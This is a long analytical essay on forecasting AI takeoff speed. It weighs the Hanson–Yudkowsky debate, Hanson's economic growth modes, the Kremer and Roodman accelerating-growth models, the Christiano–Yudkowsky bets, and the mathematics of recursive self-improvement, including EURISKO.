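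Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's own abstractions had to meet the same standard, and asked whether they were any better if the models of growth economics were only loosely tied to the data. Both had a fair point. Economists have tested their models extensively, but only on economies in which humans do the thinking. Yudkowsky designed his ideas about optimization to cover the change from human to machine thinking, but hardly anyone had tested them.

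### Birds, black holes and the first replicator

Yudkowsky compared extrapolating from human history to self-improving AI with extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere. If someone plotted the bird's height against its wingbeats near the ground and extended the line into space, the line would be wrong because wings need air to push against. A trend can depend on a condition that hardly varied while people were collecting the data, in which case the data won't show that dependence.

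The comparison assumes that we know what corresponds to the air. Yudkowsky thought it was human brains working at a constant speed. But a bird that leaves the atmosphere does worse than the trend predicts, and he expected AI to do better. A sceptic could use the same comparison to argue that AI will stall when it outruns the human institutions and slow experiments it relies on. Air thins gradually, with the pressure halving about every five and a half kilometres, so an observer would see the bird struggling long before it reached space. If AI takes over research gradually, forecasters might likewise see the old trends start to shift before they fail completely.

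A rule that works well under ordinary conditions can also fail under extreme ones, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a gas that becomes a black hole. Physicists can calculate how much a gas heats up as they compress it, but the rule becomes useless once so much matter is in so small a space that gravity overwhelms everything else. For a mass equal to the Sun's, this happens within a radius of about three kilometres.

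Physicists learned this from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which they had tested on the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight long before they detected two black holes merging in 2015. They can therefore calculate where the gas law fails and describe what happens instead. The comparison supports Yudkowsky's negative point well, but it is persuasive partly because the physics has been tested, and he had no such theory for AI.

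There are a few partial candidates for that missing theory:

- Physics limits how much computation a machine can do. Those limits appear to be far above the human brain, and they don't tell us how quickly an AI would approach them.
- Economists have growth models in which machines do research, but they have estimated the returns to research mostly from the work of humans.
- Machine learning researchers have found that a network's prediction errors fall in a regular way as they add data and computing power. They have used this to predict the errors of large networks before training them. But it does not tell them how good a larger network will be at inventing better training methods, which is what the strength of the loop depends on.

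None of these does for self-improving AI what relativity does for the gas. We have good reason to expect the old trends to fail somewhere, but no tested account of what comes next. That is a reason to be very uncertain about what a self-improving AI would do, and it counts equally against confident forecasts of an explosion and of steady growth.

Yudkowsky also used a past example, the first molecule to copy itself. In "The First World Takeover" he wrote that nothing accumulated during the roughly nine billion years before it, since a star that burned longer did not make later stars burn longer. He imagined a molecule with a one in 10^30 chance of forming, which then made ten billion copies of itself. The copying alone would make the pattern ten billion times easier to find, but he thought the copying errors mattered far more. Some faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and errors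 in their copies led to better ones still. He concluded that nobody could have foreseen life by extending earlier trends.

Hanson accepted this history, except that he thought life probably began before the Earth did. The history shows that a new kind of feedback can transform the world even if it looks insignificant at first by any obvious measure. But the transformation can be slow. By the dates in Hanson's list of fossils, more than three billion years passed between the first cells and the first many-celled animals. Yudkowsky also picked this case because it turned out to matter. To know how often a new feedback loop transforms anything, we would have to count the ones that came to nothing too. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that thinking about causes would have helped him either. He wrote that without hindsight he might have expected the replicator to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

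A few days later Yudkowsky published *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole universe up to the first humans but have never seen an intelligence. Skeptic supposes that brains might work 50% faster than natural selection, and so would take the lead after another eight billion years. Believer thinks they will be about a thousand times faster. Skeptic finds this ridiculous, arguing that brains have no ribosomes to build things with and are bound to meet diminishing returns. Skeptic also argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Believer has only vague answers, and eventually makes the seemingly very bold prediction that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

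When a commenter asked how the dialogue differed from a surface analogy, Yudkowsky admitted that it was one and that it proved nothing. He wanted to counter the habit of dismissing predictions because they sound absurd. Another commenter observed that the dialogue makes radical change look possible but doesn't show that it is probable.

The dialogue also depends on readers knowing how the story ends. In 2010 Hanson wrote a satire with the opposite moral, in which theorists discover why cities work and design one so much better than the rest that everyone wants to live there. They could then use the profits to conquer the world. Hanson argued that nobody worries about this because cities improve by getting many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds. But he and Yudkowsky already disagreed about whether minds improve that way, so the satire proves no more than the dialogue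 did.

### Choosing what to compare

Philosophers and statisticians call part of this difficulty the reference class problem. Suppose you want to know the chance that a particular aircraft will crash. You could use the crash rate for all aircraft, for aircraft of the same make, or for aircraft the same company has flown in the past ten years. Your aircraft belongs to all these classes, and the rates differ. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics.

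A self-improving AI also belongs to many classes. If we class it with innovations that sped up economic growth, we might expect another jump in the growth rate. If we class it with tools that help make better tools, we might expect a short burst of progress that soon runs out. If we class it with natural selection and human brains as a new kind of optimizer, we might expect it to transform the planet. Reichenbach's advice doesn't settle which class to use, because no past case contains the whole feedback loop and the major growth speed-ups are too few for reliable statistics.

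Yudkowsky thought this was a good reason to think about causes instead, but causal reasoning needs reference classes too. A chemist who predicts that hemlock will kill Socrates treats its poison, coniine, as one of a class of molecules that behave in a certain way. This works because the class is huge and its members behave very regularly. Breaking a problem into parts helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole. That is true of hemlock, but mostly not yet of AI that does its own research.

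Yudkowsky's warning about Moore's law closely resembles the Lucas critique, an argument from Hanson's own field, economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticized other economists for using relations estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies. People may respond to a new policy by changing their behaviour, which changes the relation. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the finding that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Governments could not rely on this relation to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Once people expected the inflation, workers asked for higher wages to match, and firms had no reason to hire more of them.

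In 2008 Yudkowsky asked which is usually right when a trend conflicts with an argument about causes, and found it hard to think of a case. One case is the Phillips curve, the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the trade-off would disappear if governments tried to exploit it, and in the 1970s several countries had both high inflation and high unemployment. But sometimes the trend is the better guide. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade, because a growing population would compete for a limited supply. Simon relied on the long record of falling prices. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, though Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

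Lucas thought economists could still use past data if they based their predictions on things that a new policy would leave unchanged, such as people's preferences. To apply this to AI, we would have to find something that stays the same when machines replace human researchers. Yudkowsky proposed the relation between search effort and improvement. Hanson's best reply to Yudkowsky's warning would probably be that the pattern in his series of growth modes had already continued through several changes of cause, since what drove growth among foragers was not what drove it among farmers or factory owners. But the series contains only about three such changes, and Yudkowsky was right to ask why they resembled each other, because without an answer we can't tell whether the next one should resemble them too.

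### How the forecasts turned out

On one point in their debate, general-purpose language models look more like what Yudkowsky expected than what Hanson did, if Yudkowsky described Hanson's view correctly. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", published on 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would probably need a whole mind to match humans at even one demanding job, such as biological research. He compared an AI with humanlike ability in a single field to an economy that could make toasters and nothing else. He understood Hanson to expect many specialized AIs that traded skills with each other, but warned that he might be misrepresenting him.

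But he also described a possibility he thought less likely, in which programmers with only partial insight build an AI that does many tasks well but cannot handle modifying itself. They might then push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability, perhaps with huge amounts of hardware. He said this would count against him to some degree, and it describes the first years of large language models fairly well.

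Yudkowsky later admitted that he had been wrong about the pace. In written comments from September 2021, included in a discussion by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, he said that deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture he had argued to Hanson. Two months later he added that arguing with Hanson had made him much too conservative, and that he thought reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He was right about how general the systems became, but they became general because people trained them on more data with more hardware. AIs rewriting themselves had little to do with it, so his mistake is no evidence for the feedback loop at the centre of his argument.

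Christiano relied on trends more directly than Hanson had. In September 2021, he and Yudkowsky argued about how to predict when AI would overtake people. Christiano looked at how well AI did in a given field and how fast it was improving, then estimated when its output would match that of humans. He expected AI to take about a year to double its impact from that point, rather than weeks. He allowed for jumps in technology, but thought big ones were rare where many people were already working hard on a problem, and that many people would work on anything worth a lot of money.

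Yudkowsky accused Christiano of hiding a reference class by treating competitive manufacturing as the normal case and explaining away every exception, such as nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft, the rise of humans, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He asked Christiano to name a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. Christiano answered that AlphaGo was the kind of jump you get when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had dominated, and that such a jump wouldn't happen in an industry that had already invested trillions. He also complained that Yudkowsky kept describing events as victories for his view without having predicted them. He said Yudkowsky should state his expectations in advance if he wanted to claim that events had surprised his opponents.

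They soon had a test case. In November 2021, as Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues recorded, Yudkowsky came across a new system, EfficientZero, which learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind had trained an earlier system, MuZero, on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky thought that if the jump was as big as it looked, it flatly contradicted Christiano's view. But an outside estimate put the real gain in efficiency at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that earlier gains had been about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so this one was not unusual. DeepMind then published similar results. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was standard for software, and conceded a point to Christiano.

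Christiano did less well when he bet against a trend. In September 2021 he expected competitors to erode the high prices Nvidia charged for AI chips, and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chipmaker TSMC. He had already lost a similar bet over the previous year. Nvidia's shares then rose far more than TSMC's. But he also expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before the technology became overwhelmingly powerful, which Yudkowsky said his own model more or less ruled out. Spending has since grown to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is closer to what Christiano expected.

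The two also made a more formal bet, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), giving his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes one of the company's researchers as saying that the model had the same time limits as the students and no tools or internet access. Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought it unlikely that an AI would succeed. An observer who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because he gave the result twice the probability. If no AI had won gold, the observer should have trusted Christiano only about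 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky.

Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also warned that the bet would reveal little about extrapolating trends, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had worked on the problem. He was wrong about how soon AI would win gold, but the way it happened fits his general view fairly well, because a slightly worse version came first, reaching silver-medal standard only in July 2024.

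Christiano's method did well on Atari, where there was a trend to extend. The Olympiad had no such trend, and both men were too cautious about it. Neither case tests Yudkowsky's warning, because human researchers were still doing most of the work that improved AI. Christiano expected AI to help with that work for years before any explosion. It might first double the speed of AI research, then double it again in six months, and again in three. Yudkowsky agreed that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one, but thought the gap might be a month or an hour. A gap that short would clearly show that Christiano was wrong. A gap of several years would fit Christiano's view better, but it would not refute Yudkowsky, who also thought that progress might begin slowly, still driven by humans, before it started to build on itself.

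## Extending the long record of economic growth

Hanson wanted above all to extrapolate the growth of the world economy. He estimated that growth has become more than ten thousand times faster since people lived by hunting and gathering. Anyone who expects growth to continue at today's rate has to explain why the rate should stop changing now.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson worked out the pattern in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a 1998 paper he revised in 2000. He took the economist Brad De Long's history of world output and replaced its oldest figures with newer estimates of prehistoric population. This gave him 54 data points from two million BC to the present. His unit was the output of one person living at subsistence, so for most of history his series is nearly a count of people.

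Hanson tried to describe the whole record as a few growth modes, or periods of steady doubling, each overtaking the last. He first fitted a sum of four exponential curves, minimizing the squared errors in the logarithm of output so that a 10% miss counts equally in a tiny economy and a huge one. The average error was 1.8%. But one curve, which doubled every 58 years, matched nothing he could identify in history and seemed only to smooth the start of the industrial era.

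So he tried combining them differently, taking the total to be (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is the output from the old mode and y the output from the new one. When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A large a makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, and an a near zero makes the change very gradual. Three curves were now enough, with an average error of 1.7%. Farming displaced hunting fairly sharply (a = 2.4), which makes sense if they competed for the same land and labour. Industry took over slowly (a = 0.094).

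Hanson added the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode, though brain size isn't economic output. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, presented the pattern to general readers with slightly different numbers.

| Era | Doubling time, 2000 paper | Speed-up over previous era, 2000 paper | Doubling time, 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
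| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | about 15 years |

Output was doubling about every 15 years in the late twentieth century, whereas 6.3 years is the doubling time that Hanson's curve approaches as the industrial mode takes over completely. He estimated that this mode would only begin to outweigh the older one in 2020.

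### The step to a fourth mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed the next speed-up would be about as large as the earlier ones. In the 2000 paper he started from 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days. Dividing by 250, 150 and 140 gives roughly 9, 15 and 16 days, which he reported as 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

The 2008 article uses speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, where the lower figure comes from the fall in doubling time from 900 years to 15, and forecasts a new doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The published range fits the older figure of 6.3 years, which gives 9 to 38 days.

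So the best-known version of the forecast depends on a growth rate that the world economy has never had and does not seem to be approaching. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found that the doubling of world output that ended in 2019 took 19 years. His figures leave out De Long's allowance for new and better goods. With a similar allowance, the doubling would have taken about 16 years, which is still far from six. If we start from 19 years, Hanson's method gives a next doubling time of about one to four months. That is several times slower than he said, but still at least about sixty times faster than today.

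By Hanson's count, output doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, so a new growth mode already looks overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts for sixteen doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the new mode should arrive around 2075. If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and it might grow a million-fold within two more years.

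### Why anyone should believe it

The best argument for Hanson's method is that it would have worked tolerably well before. A scholar in 1700 who knew that output doubled every 900 years, and that the two earlier speed-ups were about 150-fold and 250-fold, could have used it to predict that output would double every four to six years in the next growth mode. The actual figure was about 15 years, so the prediction would have been wrong by a factor of three or four. Predicting that the farming rate would continue would have seemed much more sensible at the time, but would have been wrong by a factor of 60.

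Hanson looked at the whole economy instead of particular inventions because most inventions improve one part of a large system, and improving one part brings smaller and smaller gains to the whole. Fire, writing and computers were all important, but he thought none of them had changed the basic growth rate. Only a few innovations have, so their record is some of the only direct evidence about what another such innovation would do.

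Hanson offered a rough explanation of why the jumps happen. A faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, and until then it may exist only in a small part of the economy. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. This at least suggests that science was growing at the industrial rate long before everything else was. He also noted that computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades.

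The 2008 article argues that machines able to do most human mental work could cause the next jump. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and it takes decades to raise and train a worker. Factories could make machine workers as fast as they were needed, and their cost would fall as computers got cheaper. This argument does not require the machines to redesign themselves or become smarter than people.

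Hanson was fairly cautious about this extrapolation. He told Yudkowsky there was a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper, he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days.

### One accelerating curve

Others fit a single curve to the same history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues closely fitted two thousand years of world population estimates with an equation in which the growth rate rises with the number of people. If growth speeds up enough with size, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Their equation reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, though they seem to have picked the day as a joke.

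The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). If each person has the same chance of thinking of something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use each idea at once. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which increased the population rather than income per person. The larger population then produced ideas faster. Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size for most of the past million years.

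He also had evidence that didn't depend on the shape of the curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them. This is roughly what happened. The test is a useful check on the mechanism, although there are only a few such regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

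Roodman applied the same approach to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treats history as partly random, so a plague or a lucky invention can change the course of later growth. He estimated that the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, which makes the growth exponent r in dA/dt = kAʳ about 1.55. An r of 1 would mean steady exponential growth, and a higher r means the growth rate itself rises. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a similar range for r, from 1.5 to 1.75.

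With an exponent of 1.55, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Output last doubled in the 19 years up to 2019, so the next doublings would take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's median date is earlier, 2047 give or take 16 years, because he fitted the curve to the whole record and recent growth has been below it. He put the chance that output never becomes infinite at about one in 10^69.

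He didn't believe this literally. Output can't exceed what available energy and materials allow, and when he added a stock of natural resources that production used up, one of his simulated economies grew rapidly and then collapsed. He concluded that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and might boom or crash. The figure of one in 10^69 holds only if the equation is right.

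The futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed a third pattern, doubly exponential growth. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), he argued that computing power per dollar had grown this way, with its doubling time falling from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at the end. In his model, better computers add to what people know about building computers, which on its own gives ordinary exponential growth. He then multiplied the rate at which that knowledge grows by a computing budget that also grows exponentially, which makes growth speed up forever without reaching infinity on any particular date.

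Kurzweil assumed the growth of the budget instead of deriving it from the loop, so the acceleration comes partly from his assumption. The acceleration also hasn't continued. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch found in 2022 that graphics processors' performance per dollar had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006.

### The loop that was already there

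These models differ in the feedback they assume. Within each of Hanson's modes, the economy grows at a constant rate, and its size affects that rate only if it helps to start a new mode. In Kurzweil's model, the feedback comes through computers. In Kremer's, more people find more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people. In Roodman's broader version, output funds people, machines and research, all of which raise output.

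Kremer's loop is a problem for the claim that the past contained nothing like a self-improving AI. If he is right, the products of human thought have been increasing the amount of human thinking for thousands of years, and this is why growth accelerated. Yudkowsky partly accepted this when he worked out how farming led to a hundred times as many people in some places. But he treated it as an occasional effect, whereas in Kremer's model it happens all the time and explains most of the growth curve.

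Kremer's work still gives us a reason to expect AI to speed up growth, even if Yudkowsky was wrong about AIs rewriting their own algorithms. Kremer's loop added brains without improving them, and each new person took about twenty years to grow up and learn a trade. An AI could copy itself in minutes, which would make the same loop run much faster. It might also make the copies better, but human history contains no loop that improved the brains it added.

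### How much of the record is guesswork

All of these curves rest on poor data, because nobody measured world output before modern times. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates nearly everyone uses, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman used error ranges of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

Estimates of income are even less direct. De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when people were richer. In his account on the Equitable Growth website, each extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per head. He used this relation to infer incomes back to a million BC from estimates of population growth. Roodman pointed out that De Long was applying a pattern from the period when people were escaping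 subsistence to the long period before they did. De Long also increased growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman objected that goods had also improved between 800 and 1800.

The evidence is weakest for the hunting era. Hanson had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million at some point between a million and 500,000 BC. He placed the second at 750,000 BC, which makes growth look steady, with doubling times of about 220,000 years before that date and 250,000 after it. If we move the second estimate to a million BC, which the source allows equally well, the doubling times become about 180,000 and 330,000 years.

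The figure of half a million may be a mistake. It comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, and Roodman found that the land area and population density in that paper multiply to 9.65 million people. Roodman wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed that the paper contained an error, but it isn't clear which number is wrong. The figure matters because the first of Hanson's two jumps within human history depends on how fast hunters multiplied, and we have very few other figures for estimating that.

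Roodman tested his result by shifting all his figures up or down together, with larger shifts for older dates. His projected date for infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050. So the general finding that growth was once extremely slow and is now fast holds. The test is weaker evidence about the path in between, because it doesn't cover separate errors in neighbouring centuries, which could create a sudden jump in the data or hide a real one.

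### Separate modes or one curve

Hanson and Roodman disagree about that path. Hanson's four curves, added together, had an average error of 1.8%, while the best single accelerating curve he tried had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But four exponential curves have eight adjustable numbers, more than twice as many as the curve he compared them with, so they were bound to fit better. His extra curves are also hard to take literally. A curve that doubles every 15 years, traced back from 1900, falls below the output of a single person by about 1400.

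Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting the next century. The model that adds four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the 37-fold growth in De Long's series. The three-curve model that Hanson preferred, and used to forecast a doubling time of weeks, predicted only 22-fold growth.

Roodman's curve underpredicts output during the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and ran it forward many times, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the runs. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, each time fitting the curve to data up to the previous date, and output was again unusually high. For every date since 1990, output was low compared with the runs. A single smooth curve with random shocks shouldn't miss in the same direction so many times in a row, so the nineteenth century probably was a real break.

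Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed this evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He doubted that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the economy before the twentieth century, and thought the data too poor to show whether growth had been accelerating much before the Industrial Revolution. He guessed that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. Roodman replied that the curve can reach infinity in finite time without that relationship, as long as the amount of growth is proportional to the economy's size raised to any power above 1. But he accepted that accelerations might come in separate episodes, and that the data might be too poor for elaborate statistics to be much better than verbal argument.

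Roodman also noticed that the choice matters less for the distant future than it seems to. If Hanson's modes kept arriving, each a hundred times faster than the last, the economy would double in hours or less in the mode after next, and growth would accelerate without limit, as it does on the single curve. The choice matters more for how much warning we would get. On the single curve, growth should rise noticeably for decades before anything dramatic happens. With separate modes, the new sector may be too small to affect the total until shortly before it takes over. For instance, an automated sector that doubled every year or two would add between 4 and 10 percentage points to world growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, but hardly anything a few years earlier.

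### Why growth stopped accelerating

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly constant rate for about 150 years.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains both the long acceleration of growth and its end with the same feedback loop. While more output led to more people, growth sped up because labour, machines and technology all increased together. Then families began to have fewer children as they got richer, so more output still paid for more machines and research but no longer produced more workers and inventors. Machines and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating.

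This trend failed because a condition behind it changed, which is a reason not to simply extend Roodman's curve to 2047. But the acceleration might restart if AI could do the work of people, because economies could then turn output into more workers again. Hanson now worries about the opposite case, in which population shrinks before machines can replace people, and innovation nearly stops.

Growth economists disagree about whether economies naturally grow at a steady exponential rate. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) points out that the usual models produce such growth only if the benefits that spill over from one innovation to others have exactly the right strength, a condition that evidence from firms and products does not support. He proposes a model in which a constant number of new goods appears each year.

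Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't account for, across many countries and periods. They found that it grows by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% by the time it reaches 200. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, had already applied the idea to the distant past and found that the yearly gain stayed roughly constant between increases around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

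If Philippon's dates are right, Hanson's industrial transition was several smaller ones, and a list of past jumps should include more modest cases. That would make a hundredfold speed-up look less typical. But Philippon's findings are about productivity, and total output can grow faster than productivity if the number of workers and machines also grows. For most of history, population growth accounted for most of the growth in output.

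### The wrong graph

Yudkowsky complained, with Hanson's series in mind, that forecasters plot output against time when they should plot it against optimization power. He called the series "pure phenomenology", meaning that it describes how fast output grew without explaining why.

Yudkowsky compared two candidates for the next big innovation. If it were IQ-raising drugs, he could believe in a seven-year doubling time afterward. If it were an AI that thinks millions of times faster than people and improves its own code, he saw no reason why the doubling time should be as long as a month. Hanson's method gives the same forecast in both cases, so Yudkowsky thought the forecast must be much too fast for the drugs and much too slow for the AI.

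Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional, meaning that it described what to expect before we know which innovation comes next. He had not claimed that every possible innovation would lead to the same growth rate, and he was unsure which ones would have which effects. Similarly, an insurer can give the average life expectancy of sixty-year-olds without denying that smokers die younger.

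This is a fair defence of the estimate, but it leaves the estimate with little relevance to self-improving AI. An insurer stops using the average once it knows that a customer smokes. Hanson himself had narrowed the possibilities in an article of the same month, which argued that the next jump would probably come from something that replaced or greatly improved human labour. His favourite candidate was software copies of human brains. A doubling time of a month might be reasonable for an economy full of cheap, fast workers with human minds, but the estimate is much weaker evidence about machines that keep getting better at designing their successors.

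The objection is weaker against Kremer and Roodman. Their equations relate growth to the number of people or the size of the economy, and they use the calendar only to work out dates. Kremer's model is already close to the graph that Yudkowsky asked for, with thinkers as the input and ideas as the output. To extend it to AI, we would have to decide how many human thinkers one AI counts as. That is fairly easy if the AI does the same work as a person at ten times the speed, but very hard if it has ideas that no number of people would have had.

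Yudkowsky's own graph has the same difficulty. He never drew it with real data, and neither optimization power nor improvement has an agreed unit. He thought rough, qualitative conclusions were enough, but without units nobody can check whether the past fits the shape he had in mind.

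## The mathematics of feeding improvement back into itself

Yudkowsky never drew his graph with real data, but he argued in "Recursive Self-Improvement" (2008) that once an AI begins to improve itself, its progress should either stall or explode, with very little room for anything in between. If he was right, the steady growth of the past is a poor guide to AI, because steady growth is the least likely outcome for a self-improving system.

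### From bonds to the keyhole

The argument begins with two observations. Natural selection worked on brains with roughly constant strength, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains then stayed about the same while people used them to build up knowledge and technology, which grew exponentially or a little faster. The first observation depends on how we interpret the evolution of brains. Yudkowsky himself had doubts about the second. He admitted in a postscript that he took the idea of exponentially growing knowledge from Kurzweil and wasn't sure humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all the time before. He thought physical output was a safer example.

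Suppose you own a $100 bond that pays $10 a year. If you spend the interest, you will have received $300 after thirty years. If you use it to buy more bonds at the same rate, you will have gained about $1,645. Yudkowsky wrote the first case as y = f(t), where the total depends only on elapsed time, and the second as dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of growth depends on the total so far. With the reinvested bonds, f(y) is a tenth of y, so the total grows exponentially.

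Brains have produced knowledge that helps produce more knowledge, but so far that knowledge has not been used to redesign brains. A self-improving AI would use what it learned to redesign itself. Yudkowsky thought that with this feedback, small differences in returns would have enormous effects. If returns diminish slightly too fast, each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size and progress dies out, but if they diminish slightly too slowly, progress runs away. An AI would improve at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at a rate within the narrow range between these outcomes, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

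A short calculation shows why he expected a capable AI to improve explosively. Suppose that with a fixed number of unchanging brains, knowledge would grow in proportion to what people already know. The growth exponent r in dA/dt = kAʳ is then 1, as it is for the reinvested bond. Now suppose knowledge also improves the brains, so that a tenfold increase in knowledge makes them 58% more productive. This raises r to 1.2, and any r above 1 takes the curve to infinity in a finite time. Much weaker feedback would also take it to infinity, but later.

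The weak point is the assumption that r starts at 1. In Kremer's account, the number of thinkers grew along with knowledge for most of history, so we can't infer directly from the past what a fixed number of brains would have achieved. If their progress would have slowed, r starts below 1, and better brains may or may not raise it above 1. Economists have tried to estimate this from data on research.

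The bond is also an odd example for Yudkowsky to choose. Reinvesting the interest turns linear growth into smooth exponential growth, which neither stalls nor explodes, so the bond passes through the keyhole. This happens because the interest rate stays the same as the investor gets richer. His argument needs a rate that rises with the investor's wealth.

### Chain reactions and programs that stalled

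Yudkowsky's other comparison was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 more, but keeps growing if that number is about a tenth of a percent higher, at 1.0006.

But a process can be past the threshold for explosive growth and still grow slowly enough to control, because its speed also depends on how long each round takes. At a fission factor of 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes about 1,156 rounds to double. The first nuclear reactor ran at about this factor in Chicago in 1942, and its activity doubled roughly every two minutes, which left the operators plenty of time to push the control rods back in. Growth was that slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge several seconds after the fission, which lengthens the average round to about a tenth of a second.

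The feedback may also be too weak to reach the threshold, and Yudkowsky gave two examples. One is an optimizing compiler that speeds itself up only once, because the faster version still makes the same changes to any program. The other, from "Recursion, Magic", is a cleverer compiler that runs out of time to search through all the possible changes, so a faster version would find more of them. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second might bring the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the total would never pass 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the equivalent of the fission factor is 0.2.

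The other example is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, on problems ranging from laying out computer chips to designing fleets for the war game Traveller. It became champion at Traveller without having played a human. It also had heuristics for suggesting new heuristics, and it could apply these to themselves. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat said most of the conceptual work had gone into writing the rules in a form that they could usefully change without breaking.

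Yudkowsky thought EURISKO's loop was more closed than anything before it, including natural selection and human culture. Its progress still stalled, even though Lenat stepped in to remove bad rules. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge of a problem that lets people skip most of the search. Lenat had a different explanation, which led him to spend decades on Cyc, a huge database of everyday knowledge. Hanson found Lenat's theory quite plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had ignored it. One commenter thought that EURISKO had never stalled, and that Lenat had just got bored of supervising it.

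We therefore can't tell from EURISKO what a self-improving program needs. But EURISKO does show that a program can rewrite the rules it uses to rewrite its rules and gain little. To cause an explosion, a new type of feedback loop must also be strong.

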